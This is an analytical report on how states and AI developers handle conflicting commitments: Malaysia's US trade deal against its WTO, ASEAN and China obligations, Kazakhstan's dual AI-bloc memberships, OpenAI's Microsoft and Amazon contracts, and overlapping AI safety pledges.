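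### Testing each clause against Malaysia's other promises

Malaysia belongs to the WTO and to ASEAN, whose members have removed nearly all tariffs on one another's goods. It trades with China under the ASEAN-China free-trade agreement and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which also includes Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. On 28 October 2025, ASEAN and China signed an upgrade of their free-trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur, two days after Malaysia signed its agreement with the United States there.

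The table assumes that all the agreements are in force.

| US agreement | WTO | ASEAN | China | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching import restrictions (5.1) | Contradiction if no exception applies | Contradiction if the US targets an ASEAN member | Contradiction if the US targets China | None |
| Export controls (5.2) | Tension, or contradiction if the security exception fails | Tension | Tension, or contradiction if the security exception fails | Tension if projects involve controlled technology |
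| New agreements (3.3, 5.3) | None | Tension for new agreements | Tension for new agreements | None |
| Services (2.7) | Tension | None | None | None |

**Import restrictions.** Suppose the United States puts a 50% tariff on Chinese memory chips, calls it a security measure and notifies Malaysia. Malaysia would then have to restrict those chips to a similar degree. But it has promised at the WTO to charge no tariff on chips and to treat all members' goods equally, so it could keep its promise to the United States only by breaking its promises to China. This would be an open contradiction even on Jenks's narrow definition, although it would arise only after an American notification.

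Article 5.1 can also apply to countries other than China. *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States opened trade investigations into six Southeast Asian countries in March 2026. If the United States later restricted Vietnamese electronics on economic security grounds, it could ask Malaysia to do the same to Vietnam, a fellow ASEAN member.

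Malaysia's best option would be to invoke the security exceptions in its trade agreements. The WTO exception protects the essential security interests of the state that invokes it, so Malaysia would have to explain how Chinese memory chips threaten its own security. Fear of losing access to the American market would be a weak justification.

The American agreement has no clause that gives priority to Malaysia's earlier commitments. In Article 7.1 the parties "recognize" their WTO rights and obligations, which would help Malaysia argue for a reading of Article 5.1 that respects WTO law. But the same sentence stresses each member's right to protect its security, so the United States could cite it too. Article 7.1 does not mention the agreements with ASEAN or China, but the American agreement cannot reduce those partners' rights because they never accepted it.

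**Export controls.** Malaysia had moved some way towards American policy before it signed. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit, under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin. Such chips usually need American permission for re-export anyway, so the Malaysian permit adds little to the restrictions Chinese buyers already face. A promise to match *all* American controls goes further. The November 2026 chip rule also restricts sales to Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, so matching it could require Malaysia to demand permits for chips going to its neighbours.

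How easily Malaysia could defend a refusal to export AI chips under the WTO's security exception depends on the buyer. The exception specifically covers goods that will supply a military establishment, so Malaysia could use it to defend refusing to send chips to a Chinese military laboratory. A ban on an ordinary cloud company in Shenzhen would be harder to defend.

**New agreements.** The upgraded ASEAN-China agreement is an obvious test of Article 5.3. Malaysia can argue that the article covers only "bilateral" agreements, while this one has at least eleven parties, and that the upgrade only amends an old agreement. Even if the United States disagreed, signing the upgrade would not be a breach, because Article 5.3 does not forbid new trade agreements. It only lets the United States leave if it objects to one, which it can do anyway on 180 days' notice. A duty to consult may still conflict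 with a promise to a negotiating partner to keep drafts secret, but Malaysia could usually describe the subject without handing over the text.

The earlier tariff in Article 5.3 is the 24% rate that Trump set for Malaysia in April 2025. He set it under an emergency statute, and the Supreme Court has since held that this statute does not authorise tariffs. The United States could still punish Malaysia under other laws, but it can no longer use the penalty written into the agreement.

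If Malaysia gives Chinese cloud companies better access, its deal with the United States requires it to give American companies the same access. This doesn't conflict with its promise to China, because China loses nothing. WTO rules on services may also require Malaysia to extend the access to every other member, unless the American deal is broad enough to count as an economic integration agreement, which is doubtful. Malaysia can avoid the problem by opening the sector to everyone.

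WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities. Article 2.2 of Malaysia's deal with the United States requires Malaysia to admit, without further checks, American goods that meet American or international standards. If WAICO adopted its own standard, Malaysia could recognise it alongside the American one.

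Joint projects need more care because Iran signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. A shared research programme might bring Malaysian companies together with Iranian institutes on American blacklists. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official called for non-discriminatory access to computing power and criticised unilateral coercive measures at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. The official spoke for only one member, but if WAICO made the demand a duty, that duty would directly contradict Article 5.2.

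### The government's reading and its critics

The Malaysian government denies that the agreement forces it to follow American policy. *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), published by the trade ministry, MITI, makes three main arguments. It says the two governments must hold talks before Malaysia does anything under Article 5.1. It says Malaysia will act through its own law and only where its own interests are at stake. It also says Article 5.3 applies only to future agreements and so does not affect existing ones such as the ASEAN free-trade agreement.

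The argument about future agreements is correct, because Article 5.3 refers to a "new" agreement. But the argument does not cover Articles 5.1 and 5.2, which could require measures that breach earlier agreements.

The claim about talks has less support. Article 5.1 provides for a notification, after which Malaysia "shall" act or agree on a timetable. It does not provide for consultations or refusal. The word "shared" gives Malaysia an argument that it need not act on a purely American concern, but the parties did not specify who decides whether a concern is shared.

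MITI treats two different phrases about domestic law as if they meant the same thing. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to align its export controls "through its domestic regulatory process", which describes how Malaysia should carry out the duty but doesn't limit the duty itself. The promise about blacklists is limited, because it has to be "consistent with applicable requirements of domestic laws". MITI also describes Article 5.2 as a promise to cooperate on sensitive goods, leaving out the words about aligning with all unilateral controls. It cites Malaysia's ability to sign without changing any law as proof of its sovereignty, although carrying out the agreement might require a change.

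Outside readers have generally taken the duties more literally. In *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, Finan (2025) concluded that Malaysia must match American import restrictions on request. Finan also thought the security clauses were probably aimed at China, although neither the agreements nor the accompanying fact sheets name it. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Strategic Opportunities and Risks in U.S.–Malaysia and U.S.–Cambodia Reciprocal Tariff Deals* (2025) warned that matching measures could provoke retaliation, and that nobody had defined "essential U.S. interests". The council's doubts carry some weight because it speaks for American companies, which benefit from most of the agreement.

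Beijing also took the text seriously. In November 2025 China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had grave concerns about parts of the deal and urged Malaysia to consider its long-term interests.

The critics' reading fits the wording better, but the government's reading also matters, because a state that announces a narrow interpretation before ratifying gives its partner a chance to object. If the United States then exchanged notices without objecting, Malaysia could later cite that silence in support of its interpretation. An FAQ would be weak evidence that Malaysia had announced its interpretation to the United States, and a letter signed by both governments would be much stronger.

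### What was binding at each date

Malaysia spent the following year discussing an agreement that had not taken effect. On 20 January 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia was still negotiating and wanted clear written assurances. Muhyiddin Yassin, an opposition leader, asked how the government could renegotiate clauses it considered unfair when it had apparently said it could not withdraw. The ministry replied on 4 February, according to Malay Mail, that the agreement would take effect only after both sides had exchanged notices. The ministry was meanwhile reviewing the clauses to ensure that Malaysia would carry them out subject to its constitution, laws and other international commitments, including free-trade agreements. The agreement has no conflict clause, which would have achieved roughly the same thing.

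After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani declared on 15 March that the agreement was "null and void". The government backed away from that statement the next day, then reaffirmed it on 17 March, according to CSIS. The ruling had not cancelled the agreement. Malaysia was free to decide against ratifying, but the government changed its position so often over those three days that it was unclear whether it had done so.

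In July the United States replaced its temporary tariffs with new ones, saying that its partners had failed to keep goods made with forced labour out of their supply chains. Malaysia received a rate of 10%. Malay Mail reported that it qualified because it had promised in the October agreement to ban imports of such goods, although it had still not ratified the agreement. Malaysia denies the accusation.

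Without the agreement in force, Malaysia was therefore paying a 10% tariff instead of the 19% it had signed up to. It could not count on keeping that rate. The United States was investigating Malaysia's industrial capacity and might add to the tariff, and formally abandoning the October promise could remove the reason for the 10% rate.

The November chip rule put more pressure on Malaysia, where data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the restrictions could disrupt data centres for six months, delay a quarter of the capacity under construction and reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports these figures and quotes second finance minister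 Amir Hamzah Azizan as saying "we will comply" with the rules of whichever country sets them.

Malaysia pledged to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the companies that the United States had just blacklisted. Article 5.2 would have required something similar, but it was not in force, and the United States secured the pledge through its control over the supply of chips.

On 1 December, Anwar said Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States, but would not accept similar limits on Chinese or other foreign companies. He said those companies must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*.

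Neither half of this position matches the October text. No article requires American companies to send their chips only to the United States, so Anwar appears to have been describing a new condition under negotiation. Article 5.2 makes no exception for Chinese companies. If a Chinese company made basic car chips in Malaysia, American controls would not normally block it, and Malaysia could keep both promises. If the company used American equipment to make advanced AI chips for sale in China, American rules could require a licence, and Malaysia's promise to align with those rules would apply. Anwar's position therefore conflicts with Article 5.2 only over advanced chips, which matter most to Washington.

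| Date | Event | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | Malaysia and the US sign | No duty to perform yet; a signatory should not defeat the agreement's purpose |
| 4 February 2026 | Reply to parliament | Unchanged |
| 15–17 March 2026 | "Null and void", retracted, then repeated | Still no duty to perform; doubtful whether the signatory's duty survives |
| 16 July 2026 | Malaysia signs the WAICO agreement | No duty to perform until Malaysia ratifies and the agreement takes effect |
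| Late July 2026 | US sets a 10% tariff | The tariff binds importers under American law; the trade agreement remains unratified |
| 1 December 2026 | Anwar's line on American and Chinese companies | A negotiating position that creates no new duty; American export rules apply regardless |

On present evidence, Malaysia has not breached its agreement with either Washington or Beijing. If it ratified the October text unchanged, several tensions would become duties it might not be able to meet.

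Cambodia and Indonesia have also concluded trade deals with the Trump administration, and both are founding members of WAICO. Cambodia signed on the same day as Malaysia. The US-ASEAN Business Council describes Cambodia's alignment with American measures as case by case and notes that some promises apply only "to the extent possible", which gives Cambodia more room than Malaysia has. Finan gives the difference less weight and reads both agreements as requiring equivalent measures on request. In a July 2025 joint statement on the planned Indonesian deal, the United States and Indonesia spoke of *cooperation* on export controls and investment security, a weaker word than *alignment*. But Indonesia's commitments depend on the later agreement, and a lawyer should compare its clauses with Malaysia's one by one.

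### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed a declaration of accession and a joint statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). The joint statement covers regulation that favours innovation, support for startups, and research and development. On 16 July Madiyev was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement.

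The two groups' aims overlap little. Pax Silica aims to supply AI technology to trusted partners and to protect it. WAICO is meant to promote international cooperation and governance, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Russian news site Klerk.ru adds that members will exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research. None of these official or press summaries mentions a duty to buy Chinese chips, reject American export controls or stay out of other groups. A clause in the full treaty on members' other agreements could still create a conflict, so a Kazakh lawyer should look for one first.

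Two of the aims could be in tension. Kazakhstan may receive American technology through Pax Silica and then face requests to share technology through WAICO. It can keep both promises by leaving American technology out of WAICO projects, which American export law would often require anyway. A Kazakh data centre full of Chinese equipment would be harder to reconcile with the stricter published version of the Pax Silica Declaration, which refers to "only" trusted networks. But the signatories merely *seek* to build such networks, so even that would be a tension rather than a contradiction.

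China has the legal advantage because WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty and Pax Silica's declaration is not. If the two ever imposed incompatible duties on Kazakhstan, WAICO's would prevail. The treaty may not bind Kazakhstan yet, however. Yicai reported that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and that the Chinese foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first to do so. Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it. The date more likely refers to the decree, because the Russian foreign ministry still had to notify China of the acceptance, according to Tatar-inform.

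Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, so it did not join the signatories' common understanding of which technologies need protection. Tulsa Today listed ten signatories, none of which belongs to WAICO.

### Who belongs to both groups

Published membership figures for WAICO range from 28 to 38. Twenty-nine countries signed on the first day. Reports of 28 countries joining probably omit either China or the country they are about. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These bring the total to 37. China's foreign ministry has since counted 38 founding members, which leaves one unaccounted for.

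*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) names all 24 members that Pax Silica had on 20 July. By August it had 25. The figure of 35 in some reports refers to the AI Opportunity Statement.

Kazakhstan is the only state named as a member of both groups. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reached the same conclusion in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (October 2026). Others may follow. Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, has said it is considering joining WAICO. In October, Zerkalo.az, citing a Brussels news service, reported that China had invited the European Commission to join and that the Commission had told national experts about the offer.

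Counting only the states that belong to both groups understates how many have made commitments to both powers. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia are all outside Pax Silica, yet Malaysia at least has accepted more specific duties towards Washington than any Pax Silica declaration contains. A search for dual members would find Kazakhstan but miss Malaysia, which is the harder case.

### Pressure to choose

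On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, warning that Pax Silica could be incompatible with competing initiatives. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) noted that the draft was undated. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* quoted the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" from it. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* reported that officials had not sent the letter and could still change it.

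The department has since taken much the same position in public. It said that a country taking a substantive part in initiatives with "a competing vision" for AI could not also count as a trusted Pax Silica partner, as reported in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*.

Legally, this adds nothing to what Kazakhstan promised. Neither published version of the Pax Silica Declaration has an exclusivity clause, and one participant cannot add one by describing the declaration differently afterwards. But the practical effect may be considerable, because the declaration offers access to "trusted partners" and the United States decides whom it trusts. The United States can therefore withdraw the benefit without breaking any promise, which leaves Kazakhstan exposed in much the same way as a dynamic reference would.

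Chinese officials present WAICO as open to everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that in July China submitted a position paper at the United Nations asserting every country's right to choose its own path in digital technology. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that China has to court third countries, while the United States already has a network of allies.

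China's tolerance also has limits. It has not objected to Kazakhstan's place in Pax Silica as strongly as it has to Malaysia's trade agreement, probably because Pax Silica does not oblige anyone to restrict Chinese goods, while Articles 5.1 and 5.2 of Malaysia's agreement could.

Kazakhstan has so far kept both memberships, and its officials objected in August to the idea of choosing between them. Indonesia, which is not in Pax Silica, takes a similar view. Its coordinating economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, called the two initiatives "not necessarily at odds", Starr reported. Their published aims do not necessarily conflict, but states join such groups for chips, investment and influence, which depend on the goodwill of the two governments that run them.

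### Whether overlapping institutions help the states between them

Political scientists have debated for two decades whether this kind of overlap is harmful. Kal Raustiala and David Victor coined the term *regime complex* in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). They traced how several bodies, including the WTO and the UN's food and biodiversity institutions, came to regulate the same seeds and genes. Governments took each proposal to the forum most likely to accept it, a practice called *forum shopping*. Some also created rules in one forum that deliberately contradicted those in another, to force a change in the second, which Raustiala and Victor called *strategic inconsistency*. They studied the history of only one subject in detail, so their evidence shows that these tactics occur but not how often.

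Cihon, Maas and Kemp applied the question to AI in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), drawing on the history of environmental, trade and security institutions. They argued that a central body would have more political weight and would spare poor countries the cost of sending experts to many meetings. But it might be slow and hard to reform, and it would struggle to combine demanding rules with wide membership. They concluded that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate. Their argument relies on analogy and predates WAICO by six years, so it cannot show which effect is stronger for AI.

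In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued that powerful states benefit from fragmentation because weaker ones find it harder to form coalitions across many narrow agreements. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor saw advantages in a loose set of institutions, which can adapt more easily and let willing states move ahead when a single comprehensive treaty can't be agreed.

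Malaysia's agreement fits the pessimistic account quite well. The United States negotiated with each Southeast Asian country separately and got Malaysia to promise to align with all US export controls, a promise ASEAN as a group would have been unlikely to make. But Malaysia, though the weaker party, was not helpless. It delayed ratification for more than a year and kept its access to the American market in the meantime.

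Kazakhstan offers only limited evidence for the optimists. It signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and Kazakh officials reported a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025. But the Chinese money arrived before Kazakhstan had joined either group, and the country's minerals and cheap electricity may explain both the deal and the Chinese investment. A better test will come if BIS has to decide on a large shipment of chips to Kazakhstan while the country is still in WAICO.

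## Checking developers' contracts and safety pledges

Developers also make promises to several partners at once. OpenAI, for example, has contracts with rival cloud companies and has given safety pledges to governments in North America, Europe and Asia. National courts can enforce the contracts, but the companies keep most of the terms secret. Most of the pledges, which are public, are not legally enforceable.

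### When two contracts conflict

Under contract law, a later contract with one partner does not cancel an earlier contract with another. Suppose a developer promises Cloud One that no other company will sell its models, then agrees to let Cloud Two sell them. Both contracts are normally valid. The developer can keep only one and owes damages for breaking the other, usually enough to leave the wronged partner as well off as if the developer had kept the contract. If Cloud One can prove that it lost $200 million in profit, it can claim that sum, unless the contract caps the developer's liability, as many commercial contracts do.

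State A was in much the same position with its treaties, but a national court can do more than award money. In 1852 the singer Johanna Wagner, who had promised to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre, accepted a better offer from Frederick Gye. An English court forbade her to sing for Gye, though it would not force her to sing for Lumley. A court could forbid a developer to sell through Cloud Two in the same way, although American courts usually do this only if money would be an inadequate remedy.

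Lumley also sued Gye, and in 1853 the court held that a person who knowingly induces someone to break a contract can be liable. In 1985 a Texas jury awarded Pennzoil $10.5 billion because Texaco had outbid it for Getty Oil after Getty had agreed to a deal with Pennzoil. Texaco went bankrupt and settled for $3 billion. A state that accepts servers promised in breach of someone else's treaty usually doesn't risk such liability, so Cloud Two has more reason than State C to ask what its new partner has already promised.

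Five kinds of clause cause or prevent most of these conflicts.

An *exclusivity clause* is a promise to deal with only one partner, usually for a particular product and period. Disputes tend to be about whether the clause covers a new product.

A *right of first refusal* obliges a developer to let its partner match another supplier's offer before the developer accepts it. If two partners hold this right over the same order and both match the offer, the developer has to break its agreement with one of them.

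A *priority-capacity clause* requires a cloud company to serve one customer first when chips are short. The company can promise first place to two customers and keep both promises for years, until a shortage makes that impossible. The ledger of scarce resources should list these promises and the amounts each customer may demand.

A *change-of-law clause* sets who bears the loss when a new law makes a contract impossible or more expensive to perform. It normally covers only laws and government orders, so a developer that withdraws a model to honour its own safety pledge may still owe its customers damages. The contract should therefore let the developer suspend service for safety reasons.

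An *export-compliance clause* makes delivery depend on government licences and usually requires the customer to block prohibited users. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, a foreign customer with such a clause would probably have had no claim for the interruption.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies have since narrowed that exclusivity several times. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that OpenAI could obtain new computing capacity elsewhere, but Microsoft kept a right of first refusal. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

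Under the October terms, API products that OpenAI developed with other companies remained exclusive to Azure. OpenAI could run its other products on any cloud. The companies' public summary did not define "API product".

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon that tested this boundary. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The two companies would also build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" using OpenAI's models and offer it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI developers. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's computing power, including about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI initially and another $35 billion once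 certain conditions were met.

Buying computing power from Amazon did not conflict with Microsoft's remaining rights, but selling OpenAI's models through Amazon might. The same day, Microsoft said publicly that Azure remained the exclusive provider of OpenAI's "stateless" APIs and that requests arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon would go through Azure, according to EcomCrew's *Microsoft Drops Exclusive Rights to OpenAI, Clearing Path for Amazon and Google*.

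A stateless API handles each request separately and stores nothing between requests. A stateful environment keeps an agent's memories, tool connections and user permissions so the agent can continue a long task. It may therefore be possible to keep both promises by storing the agent's memory at Amazon and sending each model request to Azure.

OpenAI's own announcements make it doubtful that the company planned to work that way. *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes the environment as running "natively" in Bedrock, and OpenAI had promised to use Trainium chips to support demand for both the environment and Frontier. If the models themselves ran on those chips, OpenAI would have had to argue that requests made inside a stateful environment were not the API calls it had reserved for Azure. The October terms exempted products that were not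 API products, and nobody outside the companies knows how the contract distinguished the two, so EcomCrew is too confident in maintaining that Microsoft's rights covered Frontier directly.

Microsoft objected, at least to any reading of the Amazon deal that would bypass Azure, but the public record does not show a breach. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI ends Azure exclusivity in amended Microsoft partnership* reports that Amazon's chief executive still called the stateful environment "upcoming" in late April, so the product most likely to cause a breach had apparently not launched. Signing a second, incompatible contract is not usually a breach unless it makes clear that the company will not perform the first, and OpenAI had given no sign of that.

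OpenAI also had strong reasons to keep the Amazon deal. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reported that Amazon's remaining $35 billion commitment would end if the cloud partnership did. In a staff memo that CNBC obtained, OpenAI's chief revenue officer wrote that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are".

On 27 April OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract. OpenAI may now "serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider" (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which lasts until 2032, is no longer exclusive. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI products (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). The next day Amazon said it could offer OpenAI's models to its customers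 (Bloomberg, *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity*, 2026).

Under the one priority clause that survived, OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure unless Microsoft is "unable or unwilling" to supply what they need (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). If AWS is still Frontier's only outside distributor, a new version of Frontier could raise the old problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI could probably keep both promises by running the new version on Azure first and selling it there itself. It would have difficulty if "ship first on Azure" meant that Microsoft must be able to sell the product. The contracts would have to define that phrase, how long Amazon has to wait, and who decides that Microsoft is unable to supply.

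### Four sets of safety pledges

In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, gave the White House a joint set of voluntary safety commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, a more international group of sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI and the UAE's G42, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. The promise was strongly worded, but each company defined for itself which risks were intolerable.

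The **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI**, published in July 2025, is far more detailed. Companies sign it voluntarily to show how they will comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally before releasing it in Europe. Outside evaluators must test the model unless the company can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

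The **White House Accord on Super Intelligence** is a short document signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and executives of six companies. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor check it as well, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

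The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

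The **Paris Call**, signed on 9 November 2026, covers more subjects in looser terms. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening arrangements for sharing information about incidents.

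The published versions of the Paris Call differ. The Dutch version lists nine governments and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom, and ten companies, the tenth being Japan's Sakana AI. The Canadian page was still open to new signatures, which could explain the additional governments on the Dutch list but not why Sakana AI is missing from it. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. The word creates no specific duty, though a government that wants outside checks would prefer a version that includes it.

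The next table shows which pledges eight major developers have signed. The EU column follows the Commission's list of August 2025.

| Company | Seoul, 2024 | EU code | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
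| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Not among the first 16 | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four and so have the most to compare:

| | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, safety chapter | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models, with risk limits set by each company | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Frontier models, no figure | Frontier models, no figure |
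| Outside checks | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Outside tests of the model, with two exceptions | An auditor checks whether the controls work | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Who learns the results | The public, with more detail for trusted bodies such as the home government | The AI Office | A committee of the company's board | The public, for findings that are not sensitive |
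| Serious incidents | No set procedure | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Find and fix the problem | Timely sharing encouraged |
| Main dates | Framework by February 2025 | Risk report normally before release | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |

### Duplication and contradiction

Most of the differences in the table create extra work for a company that has signed everything but do not force it to break a promise. Suppose OpenAI learns that one of its models was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach in Europe. Under the EU code, it must send a first report to the AI Office within five days. Under the White House Accord, it must fix the problem and keep its board committee informed. The Paris Call encourages it to tell other governments. OpenAI can meet all three by fixing the problem, reporting to the AI Office on time, and sending suitable versions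 of the report to its board committee and the other governments.

The accord and the EU code call for different outside checks. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under the EU code, evaluators test what the model itself can do. An auditor might find that a company's alarms work without checking whether the model can help make a weapon. One firm could do both jobs, but a report on the alarms alone would not satisfy the EU. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

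A shortage of qualified evaluators could make it impossible to keep all the promises at once. Six companies need auditors by the same date, and several of them also need evaluators for European releases. If the same few firms do both kinds of work, they may not have time for all of it. The EU code allows for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, and the accord's December deadline requires only that a company hire an auditor, so each company could probably meet its formal deadlines even if the testing was delayed.

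An unpublished arrangement could cause a more serious conflict. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the US government reviews frontier models, and described the process as confidential. If the framework forbade a developer to share certain findings abroad, the developer could avoid a conflict with the EU's rule on risk reports by delaying its European release. Once the model was in use, however, it could not delay an incident report in the same way. Whether the framework has such a term is unknown, so a researcher should record this as a possible contradiction and ask the developer about it. Confidentiality agreements with safety institutes need the same check.

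A safety pledge can also conflict with a sales contract. A developer that has promised a customer uninterrupted access to a model may later find a danger that its Seoul pledge requires it to act on. Unless the contract allows a safety pause, the developer has a financial reason to keep the model running, because the customer can sue for breach of contract but no government can sue for breach of the pledge. Public pledges have some legal effect in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. But the commission would have to show that the pledge was misleading, which is harder than showing that a company missed a contractual date.

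Critics of the Paris Call object mainly to its weak follow-up. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French group CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had nothing against its contents but said that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again unless regulators followed them up (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned whether the pledge can work without Google, Meta or the American and Chinese governments. These are good reasons not to rely on the Paris Call. They also help explain why it conflicts with so few other commitments, since a signatory that promises to act "where appropriate" can put almost any other duty first.

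### Safety cooperation and competition law

Under the White House Accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, and the signatories of the Paris Call want them to share information about incidents. These companies are competitors, and the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to produce less or to delay their products is among the clearest violations.

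On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

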